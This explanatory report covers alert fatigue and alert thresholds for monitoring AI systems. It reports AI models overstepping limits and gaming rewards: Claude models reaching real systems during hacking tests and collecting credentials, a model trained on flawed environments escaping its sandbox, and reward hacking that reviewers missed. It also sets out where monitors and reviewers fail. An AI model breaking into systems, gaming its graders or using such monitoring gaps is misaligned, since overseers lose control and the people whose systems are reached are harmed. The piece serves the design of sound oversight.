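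The study's records also don't show whether clinicians dismissed alerts out of fatigue or good judgment. Clinicians accepted fewer alerts when they received many repeated ones, but some of those dismissals were surely correct. For example, a doctor may dismiss the tenth reminder about a vaccine because the patient has refused it nine times.

Interviews suggest that timing and relevance also matter. A clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and having no interest in an unrelated alert that appeared. Others reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A staff survey could therefore find little alert fatigue even when everybody ignores the alerts.

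Some staff switch the alerts off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. In some of these studies, nurses' earlier experience of fatigue led staff to deliberately disable or avoid the alerts.

Security operations centers have a similar problem. Their false alarm rates typically exceed 90%, according to research reviewed by Layman and Roden. *99% False Positives* (2022), a study of analysts' views of alarms by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, found that many of the alarms analysts called false positives were benign triggers, which are true alarms that the organization has chosen to ignore. An example is a warning about a vulnerable version of Java on an old system that nobody intends to replace.

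Security teams can write an exclusion, a rule that stops a monitor from flagging a given case, so that analysts don't have to dismiss the same alert every day. But *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exclusion hides alerts from everyone until somebody removes it, whereas an analyst who ignores one alert can still look at the next.

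### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Frequent false alerts don't always make people less responsive. Air traffic control systems raise a conflict alert when two aircraft may pass too close to each other. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities and classed 47% of them as false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft came too close no more often there than at the other facilities.

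The most likely reason is that controllers rarely needed the alert. They watch the radar screen throughout their shift, and they often redirected an aircraft before the alert went off. When an alert was false, they could probably tell at a glance, whereas a nurse outside the room or an engineer who isn't looking at the trace has to go and check.

The alerts were also right about half the time, similar to the easier condition in Layman and Roden's experiment. Other air traffic systems do worse. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route facilities were nuisance alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* reports that experts classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace over 11 months as false. Wickens and colleagues' finding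 may not apply where controllers see a true alert about twice a year. Five facilities are also a small sample for ruling out a trend.

The coding agent's engineers lack both of the controllers' advantages, because nobody watches the sessions as they happen and the alerts are almost always wrong. The comparison still suggests that a false alert does less harm when the recipient can dismiss it in seconds on good evidence, so shortening the five-minute triage may protect engineers' compliance with alerts as well as save time.

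### Approval fatigue with coding agents

Users of coding agents can develop something similar to alert fatigue. Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. These prompts cover whole classes of commands and don't depend on a monitor finding a problem, so nearly all of them concern harmless commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when users stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

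Most of the commands deserve approval, so a high approval rate is not in itself evidence of carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Plans come up less often than commands and concern something users have opinions about, so the contrast is consistent with users discounting frequent requests, but also with several other explanations.

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were joining a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was usually recognizable from the information available.

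Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when they met it after 50 or more prompts. All three explanations fit this decline. The testers had seen the same box dozens of times, they may have been tired or in a hurry, and 50 harmless prompts in a row are good evidence that the next one will be harmless. Even 17% is very low, which suggests that many people start with the habit of clicking through.

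The testers may have been less careful than real users because they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the results to support replacing the prompts with its classifier. Data from ordinary use are consistent with these results. Of Claude Code's users, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Like the nurses who disabled their alarms, these users lose whatever protection the interruptions gave.

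### Engineers who monitor AI systems

There is much less evidence about the people who receive alerts from AI monitors. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 machine-learning practitioners in 11 countries. Of the challenges they described, 40% were operational overhead, a category that includes alert fatigue from false alarms, learning new tools and paying for storage. Only about 31 people answered that question, and the survey gives no separate figure for alert fatigue, so it shows that the problem exists among AI practitioners but not how common it is.

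Splunk, which sells monitoring software, sponsored a 2025 survey of 1,855 IT operations staff and engineers. Computer Weekly's *Three-quarters of UK IT teams beset by outages due to missing alerts* reports that 13% admitted to deliberately ignoring or suppressing alerts. The true share may be higher, since people seldom like to admit this, but Splunk also has a commercial reason to publicize the problem.

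The finding from other fields most likely to hold for AI monitoring is that people respond less to alerts that are usually wrong or uninformative. It appears among students in a laboratory and in clinicians' records, and the behavior of coding-agent users is consistent with it. The size of the effect does not carry over from those fields to AI monitoring. The prevalence effect is well established for pictures, but applying it to long transcripts of an agent's work is extrapolation, as is any claim about how engineers behave when one alert in 1,000 is true. Desensitization has the weakest support of the three explanations, so a company that changed only the sound or color of its alerts would be relying on the least certain evidence.

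A company can investigate why its engineers ignore alerts if it logs when each alert arrived, whether anyone opened it and what they found. Response rates that drop on the busiest days and recover on quiet ones suggest overload. If engineers neglect an inaccurate monitor on busy and quiet days alike but still answer the accurate ones, they are probably discounting it. Desensitization would show up as a slow decline in responses to a monitor whose alerts have always been few and mostly true.

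## Cases in which AI companies' monitoring did not lead to action

A company can fail to act on a problem even when its staff don't have alert fatigue. Its monitors may not cover the place where the problem occurs, or its software may discard the results. Staff may also take an alert seriously but decide that company rules don't require further action. Each of these failures occurred in at least one of four cases that came to light in 2026, but only the case about Anthropic's training environments clearly involved people dismissing correct alerts.

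| Question | Training environments (Anthropic) | Contractor traffic (Anthropic) | Break-ins during tests (Anthropic) | Tumbler Ridge (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a signal? | Yes | None on record | Not at the time | Yes |
| Did it reach someone? | Yes, but faults outpaced reviewers | No | No | Yes |
| Did they believe it? | Not always | Does not apply | Does not apply | Enough to ban the account |
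| Was there an agreed action? | A reviewer's ruling, then a fix | Blocking, which was off | None disclosed | A ban, and a call to police if the risk was credible and imminent |
| How long did it take? | Not disclosed | About 11 months to close the gap | About seven months to find the January case | Banned the same month, with no call to police before the shooting |
| Main failure | Dismissed alerts and a backlog | Missing records | Missing coverage | A disputed escalation decision |

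Three of the cases come from Anthropic, probably in part because it publishes more about its own failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards.

### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for success. Each task has an environment, which includes the instructions, the tools and the program that grades the result. If the grading is faulty, the model can earn the reward by cheating, which is called reward hacking. For example, it could edit a test instead of fixing the code.

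Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated tools reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to rule on each one the tools flagged. By spring 2026 the company was creating environments faster than it could check them, and faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April it stopped all changes to its environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and asked the teams that owned the environments to test and repair them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after they were repaired.

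Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. It has not said how often this happened, how long the environments stayed, or whether the dismissals came before or after the freeze. The backlog suggests that reviewers were overloaded. They may also have discounted flags, since Anthropic says it expects to improve the precision of its monitors, which implies that false flags were a nuisance. Some reviewers may have misjudged difficult cases.

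The rarity of the problem is a less likely explanation here than for the coding agent. If 10% of environments are faulty, and a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, about two thirds of its flags are correct. Reviewers would have no good reason to assume that the next flag was false.

In response, Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. This should prevent some wrong dismissals, but stricter checks probably take longer, and reviewers had already fallen behind. The change will work better if the monitors also become more precise, which Anthropic hopes to achieve by working more closely with the environments' owners.

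The company had responded quickly to a related problem in February. Claude Mythos Preview, a model then in training, began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and staff discarded three days of training and returned to an earlier version. The symptom was clear and staff already had a remedy, whereas someone judging a flagged environment first has to work out whether the fault is real.

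Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to reward hacking, to find out what flawed environments can do to a model. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment for tests, and attacked simulated outside systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. A training run built around 80 flawed environments is much worse than a normal run that contains a few, so the experiment can't show how much harm came from dismissing the flags. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the real break-ins described below.

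### Contractor traffic with no record of flags

In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, the blocking did not work on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models' answers. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web, which took the figures from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

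Staff received no alerts about this misuse. An empty alert queue looks the same whether there is no misuse or the misuse is going unrecorded, so staff who relied on the lack of alerts had no reason to investigate. Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026, did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low".

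After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations contained information that could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes.

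The result is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the red-teaming. Red-teamers' dangerous questions look much the same whatever their motives, and Anthropic acknowledges that someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired for such a role. If 5% of the 378 transcripts had been concerning, there would have been about a one in five chance that a random sample of 30 included none of them.

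Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely.

There were probably not too many flags to review. Sonnet 5's 1,197 flags average fewer than four a day over the 11 months, which a small team could have read. The classifiers in use in 2025 may have flagged many more, but the software kept no records that would show this.

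Anthropic acted quickly on a second problem on the same platforms once it was alerted. In April 2026 an outsider reported that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. The contractors had had access for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

### A January break-in found in August

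In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox during a test, Anthropic began checking its own tests of hacking ability. It searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's configuration error had left them connected.

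Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent's search so it could disclose the first three incidents quickly, and that the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three disclosed incidents were the only ones.

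Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including non-hacking tests and training environments. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed all the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Reading the 9.2 million transcripts would have taken people about 400 years of full-time work, at the five minutes per alert assumed for the coding agent. Such a broad first stage was practical only because a model could do the second stage.

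The search found all four known incidents, but this is limited evidence of its reliability. A method that missed 30% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also designed the search after seeing these incidents, so it may be better at finding similar incidents than unfamiliar ones.

A live alert could have changed the outcome. The sessions lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, which draws on Anthropic's October securities filing. In one session, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and reached an individual's personal information.

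Anthropic attributes the delay to a gap in its monitoring. It had built a system to review the work of its internal coding agents, but had left out evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but usually ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts, which is likely to miss a rare incident if the sample is small.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) used the episode to question Anthropic's argument that it would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving, because the company had not noticed real break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The objection is strong for tests by outside partners but weaker for the internal coding agents, which Anthropic was already monitoring. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal agents and added a classifier that can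 stop a test and alert a person. In its October filing, the company acknowledges that monitoring still does not cover every deployment.

### METR's judgment of Anthropic's monitoring

In October 2026, the outside evaluator METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what their developers intended. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public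 evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect the monitoring system. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the company's checks. Outsiders cannot judge the withheld examples. The reviewers' doubt about detection points more to gaps in coverage and records than to alert fatigue, because even fast, attentive staff cannot respond to what no monitor has found.

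### An account that OpenAI banned but did not report

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, described the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The reviewers took the alert seriously enough to act, so alert fatigue is a poor explanation for the decision not to tell the police.

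OpenAI's escalation rule was to refer users to the police only when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that the company defended a high threshold by saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that reporting users raises privacy concerns.

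Staff disagreed about how to apply the rule. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, but management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by The Decoder. Lawsuits by survivors and victims' families allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them.

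OpenAI disputes this account. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, as saying that the head of global affairs had no part in the original decision and that public relations played no role. In the quoted parts of his statement, Kwon does not address whether investigators recommended a referral. If they did, and others overruled them, the main question is who should have the authority to escalate. If the investigators thought the user's account fell short of the threshold, the problem lies in the threshold or in how they interpreted it.

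OpenAI described its procedure publicly in August 2025, two months after the ban. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*, quotes the company's announcement that a small trained team reviews users who plan to harm others and can ban them. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement", which left the company free not to refer even cases that met this threshold.

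OpenAI later loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police. O'Leary wrote that they now cover users who pose a risk of imminent violence even if they don't discuss a target, method or time in ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioral experts help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologized for not alerting the police.

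It is unclear when the new criteria took effect. O'Leary wrote in a letter dated February 26 that OpenAI brought in experts to refine them "several months ago", which suggests that the work began before the shooting. Global News asked for the exact date and got no answer. A looser threshold does not affect alerts that staff have already closed unless someone reopens them. If the criteria were in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to old cases. Canada's minister said after the shooting that OpenAI would review accounts it had previously flagged, but the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

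The ban also failed to keep the user out. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, even though it had a system for detecting people who return after a ban. This detection failure was separate from the decision about the police.

Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The Independent reports that the police had already dealt with her over her mental health. A referral about violent conversations might have led them to act differently, or it might have added little to what they knew.

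Looser criteria will also send police to more people who would never have hurt anyone, since attackers are probably rare even among users banned for violent conversations. O'Leary's letter doesn't give the number of accounts reviewers consider or the number they refer, so outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI has balanced the two risks.

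## How alert thresholds are set

When OpenAI loosened its criteria for calling the police, it accepted more needless police visits in exchange for fewer missed attackers. Anyone who sets a threshold makes a similar trade. A lower threshold catches more real problems but sends staff more false alerts, so a company needs some idea of what it gains by sending one more alert to a person. A simple estimate is:

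value of an alert = p × e × L − c

Here p is the chance that the alert is real, e is the chance that the response prevents the loss, L is the size of the loss, and c is the cost of the review.

Suppose a harmful session costs the coding agent's company $500,000 and a review costs $50. For the monitor in the earlier example, p is 0.1%. If responses prevent half the losses, an alert is worth about $250 before the review cost and $200 after it. If responses prevent only one loss in 20, the alert is worth about $25, which is less than the review costs.

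An alert is therefore worth sending when p is greater than c ÷ (e × L). With these figures, p has to exceed 0.02% if responses work half the time and 0.2% if they work one time in 20. If e is close enough to zero, the required p exceeds 100%, and no threshold makes the alert worth sending. A company in this position has to improve its response before it tunes its monitor. When protesters broke into the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee in 2012, the alarms worked as designed but the guards did not respond to them properly, so more sensitive alarms would have helped little.

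The formula extends a standard tool from weather forecasting, which Roulston and Smith apply to the fable in *The boy who cried wolf*. The villagers lose C each time they run to help, and L if a wolf comes while they stay at work. Their best policy is to run whenever the chance of a wolf is above C ÷ L, even if most of the boy's calls are false. This version assumes that villagers who run always save the sheep, so e is 1, but few responses to AI incidents are that reliable.

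The hardest number to estimate is often e, which depends on how quickly the harm unfolds, whether the person on call has the authority to stop it, and whether anyone opens the alert. The $50 cost is probably too low because it covers only the reviewer's time. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians responded less to each alert as the number of alerts grew. If engineers do the same, every extra alert also lowers the value of the others.

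An alert that is useful only as a record should be logged instead, because a log entry preserves the same information without interrupting anyone. Such records are worth keeping even if nobody responds to them at the time. Anthropic found its January break-in by searching old transcripts, and it could not count flags on its contractor platforms because the software had not kept them.

### How many alerts staff can review

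The five minutes per alert in the earlier example covered only triage. If a full review takes 20 minutes, 10,000 alerts a month take about 3,300 hours, or the work of about 21 full-time reviewers. Even if each alert is worth more than $50, the company may not be able to hire that many people.

Staff who can just keep up with the average workload will still fall behind, because alerts don't arrive at regular intervals. In the simplest standard model of a queue, alerts arrive at random, review times vary at random, and one reviewer handles the alerts in order. The average time in hours from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is then 1 ÷ (reviews the person can finish per hour − alerts arriving per hour).

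If a reviewer can clear three alerts an hour and 2.5 arrive hourly, the average time from an alert's arrival to its clearance is two hours. At 2.9 an hour, the reviewer has only 16% more work, but the average rises to 10 hours. At three or more an hour, the queue grows without limit.

Alerts will wait less time than this when several reviewers share a queue, since one reviewer can take new alerts while another is stuck on a hard case. Waits are longer when alerts arrive in bursts, which happens with AI monitors whenever one fault sets off many alerts.

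A longer wait also lowers e, the share of losses that a response prevents. If a response prevents 50% of losses after a two-hour wait but only 5% after 10 hours, an increase from 2.5 to 2.9 alerts an hour changes the value of each alert from a $200 gain to a $25 loss. A lower threshold can therefore make the company less safe, even though the monitor catches more harmful sessions.

Practitioners surveyed by Naveed and colleagues found alert thresholds difficult to set. In a later literature review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 of the 94 sources report trouble with alert quality or thresholds. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation. Little direct evidence shows which way of setting thresholds works best for AI systems, so the case for each method rests mainly on its mathematics and its record in other fields.

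### Percentiles of past scores

The easiest method starts from the number of alerts that staff can handle. Three reviewers working 160 hours a month can complete 1,440 reviews. If the company wants them busy no more than five-sixths of the time, it can send them 1,200 alerts a month. It then sorts last month's 10 million session scores from highest to lowest and sets the threshold at the 1,200th score, which is the 99.988th percentile.

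The method needs no examples of harmful sessions, which makes it attractive for a new monitor. It controls the workload but does not guarantee any level of precision. In a month with no harmful sessions, reviewers would still receive about 1,200 alerts.

Recalculating the threshold every month can hide a real change. If the threshold is set at the 1,200th-highest score and a wave of misuse raises the scores of several thousand sessions, the threshold rises too, and reviewers get their usual number of alerts the next month. It is safer to calculate the threshold from a period that staff have checked, and to plot the share of sessions above the old threshold on a dashboard.

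Thresholds are also hard to set when the judge is a language model that grades sessions from 1 to 10. It may give its highest grade to 30,000 sessions, and then no threshold will produce 1,200 alerts. The company would have to ask for finer scores, add a second check or pick sessions at random from the top group. A new version of the agent or the judge can also shift all of the scores at once, so a threshold that produced 1,200 alerts one month produces 6,000 the next.

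### Cut-offs based on cost

A company with labeled examples can use the value formula directly. Its engineers collect past sessions that people have judged harmful or harmless, then calculate how many alerts each possible threshold would have raised and how many harmful sessions it would have caught. They then plot precision against recall, which is another name for the detection rate, or the share of harmful sessions caught. The resulting precision-recall curve shows which combinations the monitor can achieve, and the company chooses one based on the costs.

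The figures below are invented for the coding agent. Each net value is the loss prevented in a month minus $50 for each alert.

| Threshold | Alerts a month | Harmful sessions caught | Precision | Net value if e = 0.5 | Net value if e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50,000 | 10 of 10 | 0.02% | $0 | −$2,250,000 |
| 0.90 | 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 0.1% | $2,000,000 | −$250,000 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 9 of 10 | 0.9% | $2,200,000 | $175,000 |
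| 0.99 | 100 | 6 of 10 | 6% | $1,495,000 | $145,000 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.95, even though it misses a harmful session that 0.90 would have caught. When e is 0.5, the average alert at 0.90 is worth $200, but the 9,000 alerts with scores between 0.90 and 0.95 lose money. They contain only one harmful session, and reviewing them costs $450,000 and prevents an expected loss of $250,000. A threshold should therefore be judged by the value of the alerts just above it, since the average can hide such losses.

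*When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off* derives a general rule by finding the threshold at which expected value stops rising. For a given monitor, the best threshold depends only on how likely the event is and how its cost compares with the cost of acting. When e is added to the rule and the coding agent's base rate is one in a million, the company should send an alert if a score is at least 200 times as common among harmful sessions as among harmless ones. If e falls to 0.05, the minimum rises to about 2,000 times.

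Those ratios are difficult to estimate from only 10 harmful sessions a month. If a monitor catches nine out of 10, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 55% and nearly 100%. The true rate may also be lower than the sample suggests, because the company can label only the harmful sessions that somebody found. L is uncertain too, because wiping a hobby project does much less damage than wiping a hospital database. Engineers can recalculate the table with several values of e and L and choose a threshold that does reasonably well with all of them.

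A company that reviews only flagged sessions also never learns what it misses below the threshold. The *Thresholding User Guide* from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, describes software that addresses this by occasionally trying other thresholds. Most of the time, the software uses the threshold with the highest expected value. It experiments again once the value gained since the last experiment exceeds the expected loss from another. Some randomness in the calculation keeps it from settling permanently on one threshold.

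Reviewing a random sample of sessions works well for common problems, such as code that fails its tests, but is much less useful for rare harm. If one of the 40,000 sessions that scored between 0.80 and 0.90 were harmful, a reviewer who read 500 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

### Error budgets and burn rates

Software engineers often use an error budget to set alert thresholds for failures that are tolerable one at a time but serious in large numbers. They choose a service level objective (SLO), such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the budget of failures they are willing to accept. They set an alert to go off when the service is using up the budget too quickly.

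Google's *Alerting on SLOs* judges alerts on service level objectives (SLOs) by their precision, recall, detection time (how long the alert takes to go off), and reset time (how long it continues after engineers have fixed the problem). Google's *How to alert on SLOs* says that no rule can make all four perfect without flooding staff with alerts.

If a team is alerted whenever the failure rate over the past 10 minutes reaches 0.1%, it could get 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet its target, because ten minutes at that rate uses only 0.02% of the monthly error budget. Averaging over 36 hours improves precision, but after a complete outage the alert would stay on for most of the next day and a half.

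Another option is to send an alert only after the failure rate has been high for an hour. Google advises against this because a complete outage would use 140% of the month's error budget before anyone was alerted. Repeated short outages might never trigger the alert, since each recovery restarts the one-hour wait.

Google's solution uses the burn rate, the speed at which a service uses its error budget. A burn rate of 1 uses the whole budget in 30 days, and a burn rate of 2 uses it in 15. Engineers calculate a threshold by multiplying a chosen share of the budget by the 720 hours in 30 days, then dividing by the length of the window in hours. Using 2% of the budget in one hour gives 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4. Using 5% in six hours gives 6, and using 10% in three days gives 1. Google's most detailed configuration adds a fourth rule with a burn rate of 3.

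| Share of budget used | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Failure rate with a 99.9% target | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 1.44% | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 0.6% | Page |
| 10% | 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 0.3% | Ticket |
| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 0.1% | Ticket |

The alert fires only when the failure rate is above the threshold in both windows. The long window filters out brief problems that use little of the budget. The short window, a twelfth as long, lets the alert clear soon after the failures stop. With the one-hour rule, a complete outage pages someone in under a minute, and the alert clears about five minutes after the service recovers.

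The coding agent handles about 13,900 sessions an hour. If the company wants 99.9% of sessions to finish without a failed tool call, its monthly budget is 10,000 failed sessions. The first rule pages an engineer when about 200 sessions fail within an hour and sessions are still failing at that rate in the last five minutes.

Monitoring vendors have adopted these settings. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, for example, lists the same burn rate of 14.4 for a one-hour window. But Google calls its numbers starting points and says the appropriate values depend on the service and on how many pages staff already receive. *Alerting on SLOs like Pros*, from the music-streaming company SoundCloud, warns smaller organizations that copying Google blindly could go badly wrong.

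Copying burn-rate thresholds can fail for AI quality targets. If a company aims for 90% of answers to be helpful, it has a budget of 10% for unhelpful ones. A burn rate of 14.4 would require 144% of answers to be unhelpful, so the alert could never fire. The company would need a lower burn rate or a longer window.

Errors by an AI judge can create the opposite problem. If the judge wrongly fails 0.5% of good sessions and the target is 99.9%, the measured burn rate is at least 5 even when nothing is wrong, and both ticket alerts stay on permanently. An update to the judge could also look like a change in the agent. The company should measure the judge's normal failure rate first and account for it when setting the target.

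Error budgets also work poorly for rare, severe harm. A target of no more than 10 harmful sessions a month would mean a budget of one in a million. A single confirmed case would use 10% of the budget within an hour, a burn rate of 72, and trigger a page. The company would then be responding to every case individually, which it could do without a budget. Google describes the same effect in small services. If a service receives 10 requests an hour and has a 99.9% target, one failure uses 13.9% of the monthly budget, a burn rate of 100.

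For small services, Google suggests generating artificial traffic or measuring several related services together. Artificial sessions could help the coding agent's engineers notice that the agent has stopped working with a rarely used programming language, but would not show how often real customers' files are in danger.

### Sequential tests for slow changes

A small but lasting decline can go weeks without crossing a daily alert threshold. Sequential tests detect it by adding up evidence over time. The best known is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

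Suppose 4.0% of the agent's code normally fails its tests, the daily figure typically varies by 0.2 percentage points, and the company wants to know if the average rises to 4.2%. Each day, the software subtracts 4.1% (halfway between the normal rate and the rate of concern) from the failure rate and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the software resets it to zero so that past good days cannot offset a later rise in failures. The software sends an alert when the total passes a limit.

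While the true rate is 4.0%, the total falls by an average of 0.1 points a day and stays near zero. If the rate rises to 4.2%, the total grows by an average of 0.1 points a day and takes about 10 days to reach the alert limit of 1.0 point.

Engineers choose the CUSUM limit by deciding how often they can accept a false alarm. If the daily figures are independent and follow a bell curve, a limit of 1.0 gives a false alarm about once every 940 days. An ordinary threshold of 4.6%, three standard deviations above normal, would give one about every 740 days and take an average of 44 days to detect the same decline, more than four times as long as CUSUM.

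AI traffic often breaks the assumptions behind those figures. Failure rates may rise every weekend or when university courses start, and one bad day makes another more likely if the same fault causes both. False alarms will then be more frequent than calculated. The team can subtract the usual weekly pattern before running the test, and it should restart the total with a new baseline after each model release. The test is no use for a single event such as a wiped database, because there is no gradual change to add up.

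### Setting one limit for many tests

Running many sequential tests together multiplies their false alarms, as it does for daily drift tests. If the company ran a separate CUSUM test on each of 200 features, and each test gave one false alarm every 940 days, the team would receive a false alarm about every five days.

The Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections apply to a batch of tests done at the same time. For continuous monitoring, it is often simpler to decide how many false alarms the whole system may produce in a month or a year, then divide that number among the tests. If 200 CUSUM tests may produce one false alarm a month in total, each test may produce one only about every 6,000 days. The company would have to raise the limit by a little over a third, so a real decline would take about 14 days to detect instead of 10.

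Astronomers use this approach at IceCube, a neutrino detector at the South Pole. Neutrinos are particles that can come from violent events in distant galaxies, and other observatories use IceCube's alerts to decide where to point their telescopes. *New Public Neutrino Alerts for Clusters of IceCube Events* (2025) proposes three thresholds based on how often random background would cross them. The lowest would produce about 20 false alerts a year, the middle one slightly more than one a year, and the highest about one every 20 years.

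The three thresholds are 3, 3.75 and 4.5 standard deviations above the background. A single test would pass the lowest threshold by chance about once in 740 tries. The published rates match those expected from about 15,000 independent tests a year, so the thresholds already allow for how much IceCube searches.

Researchers at the IceCube neutrino observatory can set alert thresholds from an expected false alarm rate because they know how the background behaves when nothing unusual is happening. AI companies rarely have such a stable background, because customers, prompts and models keep changing. They can estimate the false alarm rate from past data, but the estimate will go out of date much sooner. Tests on features that move together are also not independent, although this doesn't change the average number of false alarms.

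### Thresholds that leave time to respond

A monitor that alerts only when harm is nearly certain will have high precision, but its alerts may come too late to prevent the harm. *Fire Now, Fire Later* is about software that watches business cases, such as a possible sale, and prompts staff to step in when one seems likely to fail. It argues against simply raising an alarm at a fixed probability, such as 90%, because the total cost depends on how many cases end badly and on the cost and timing of each intervention.

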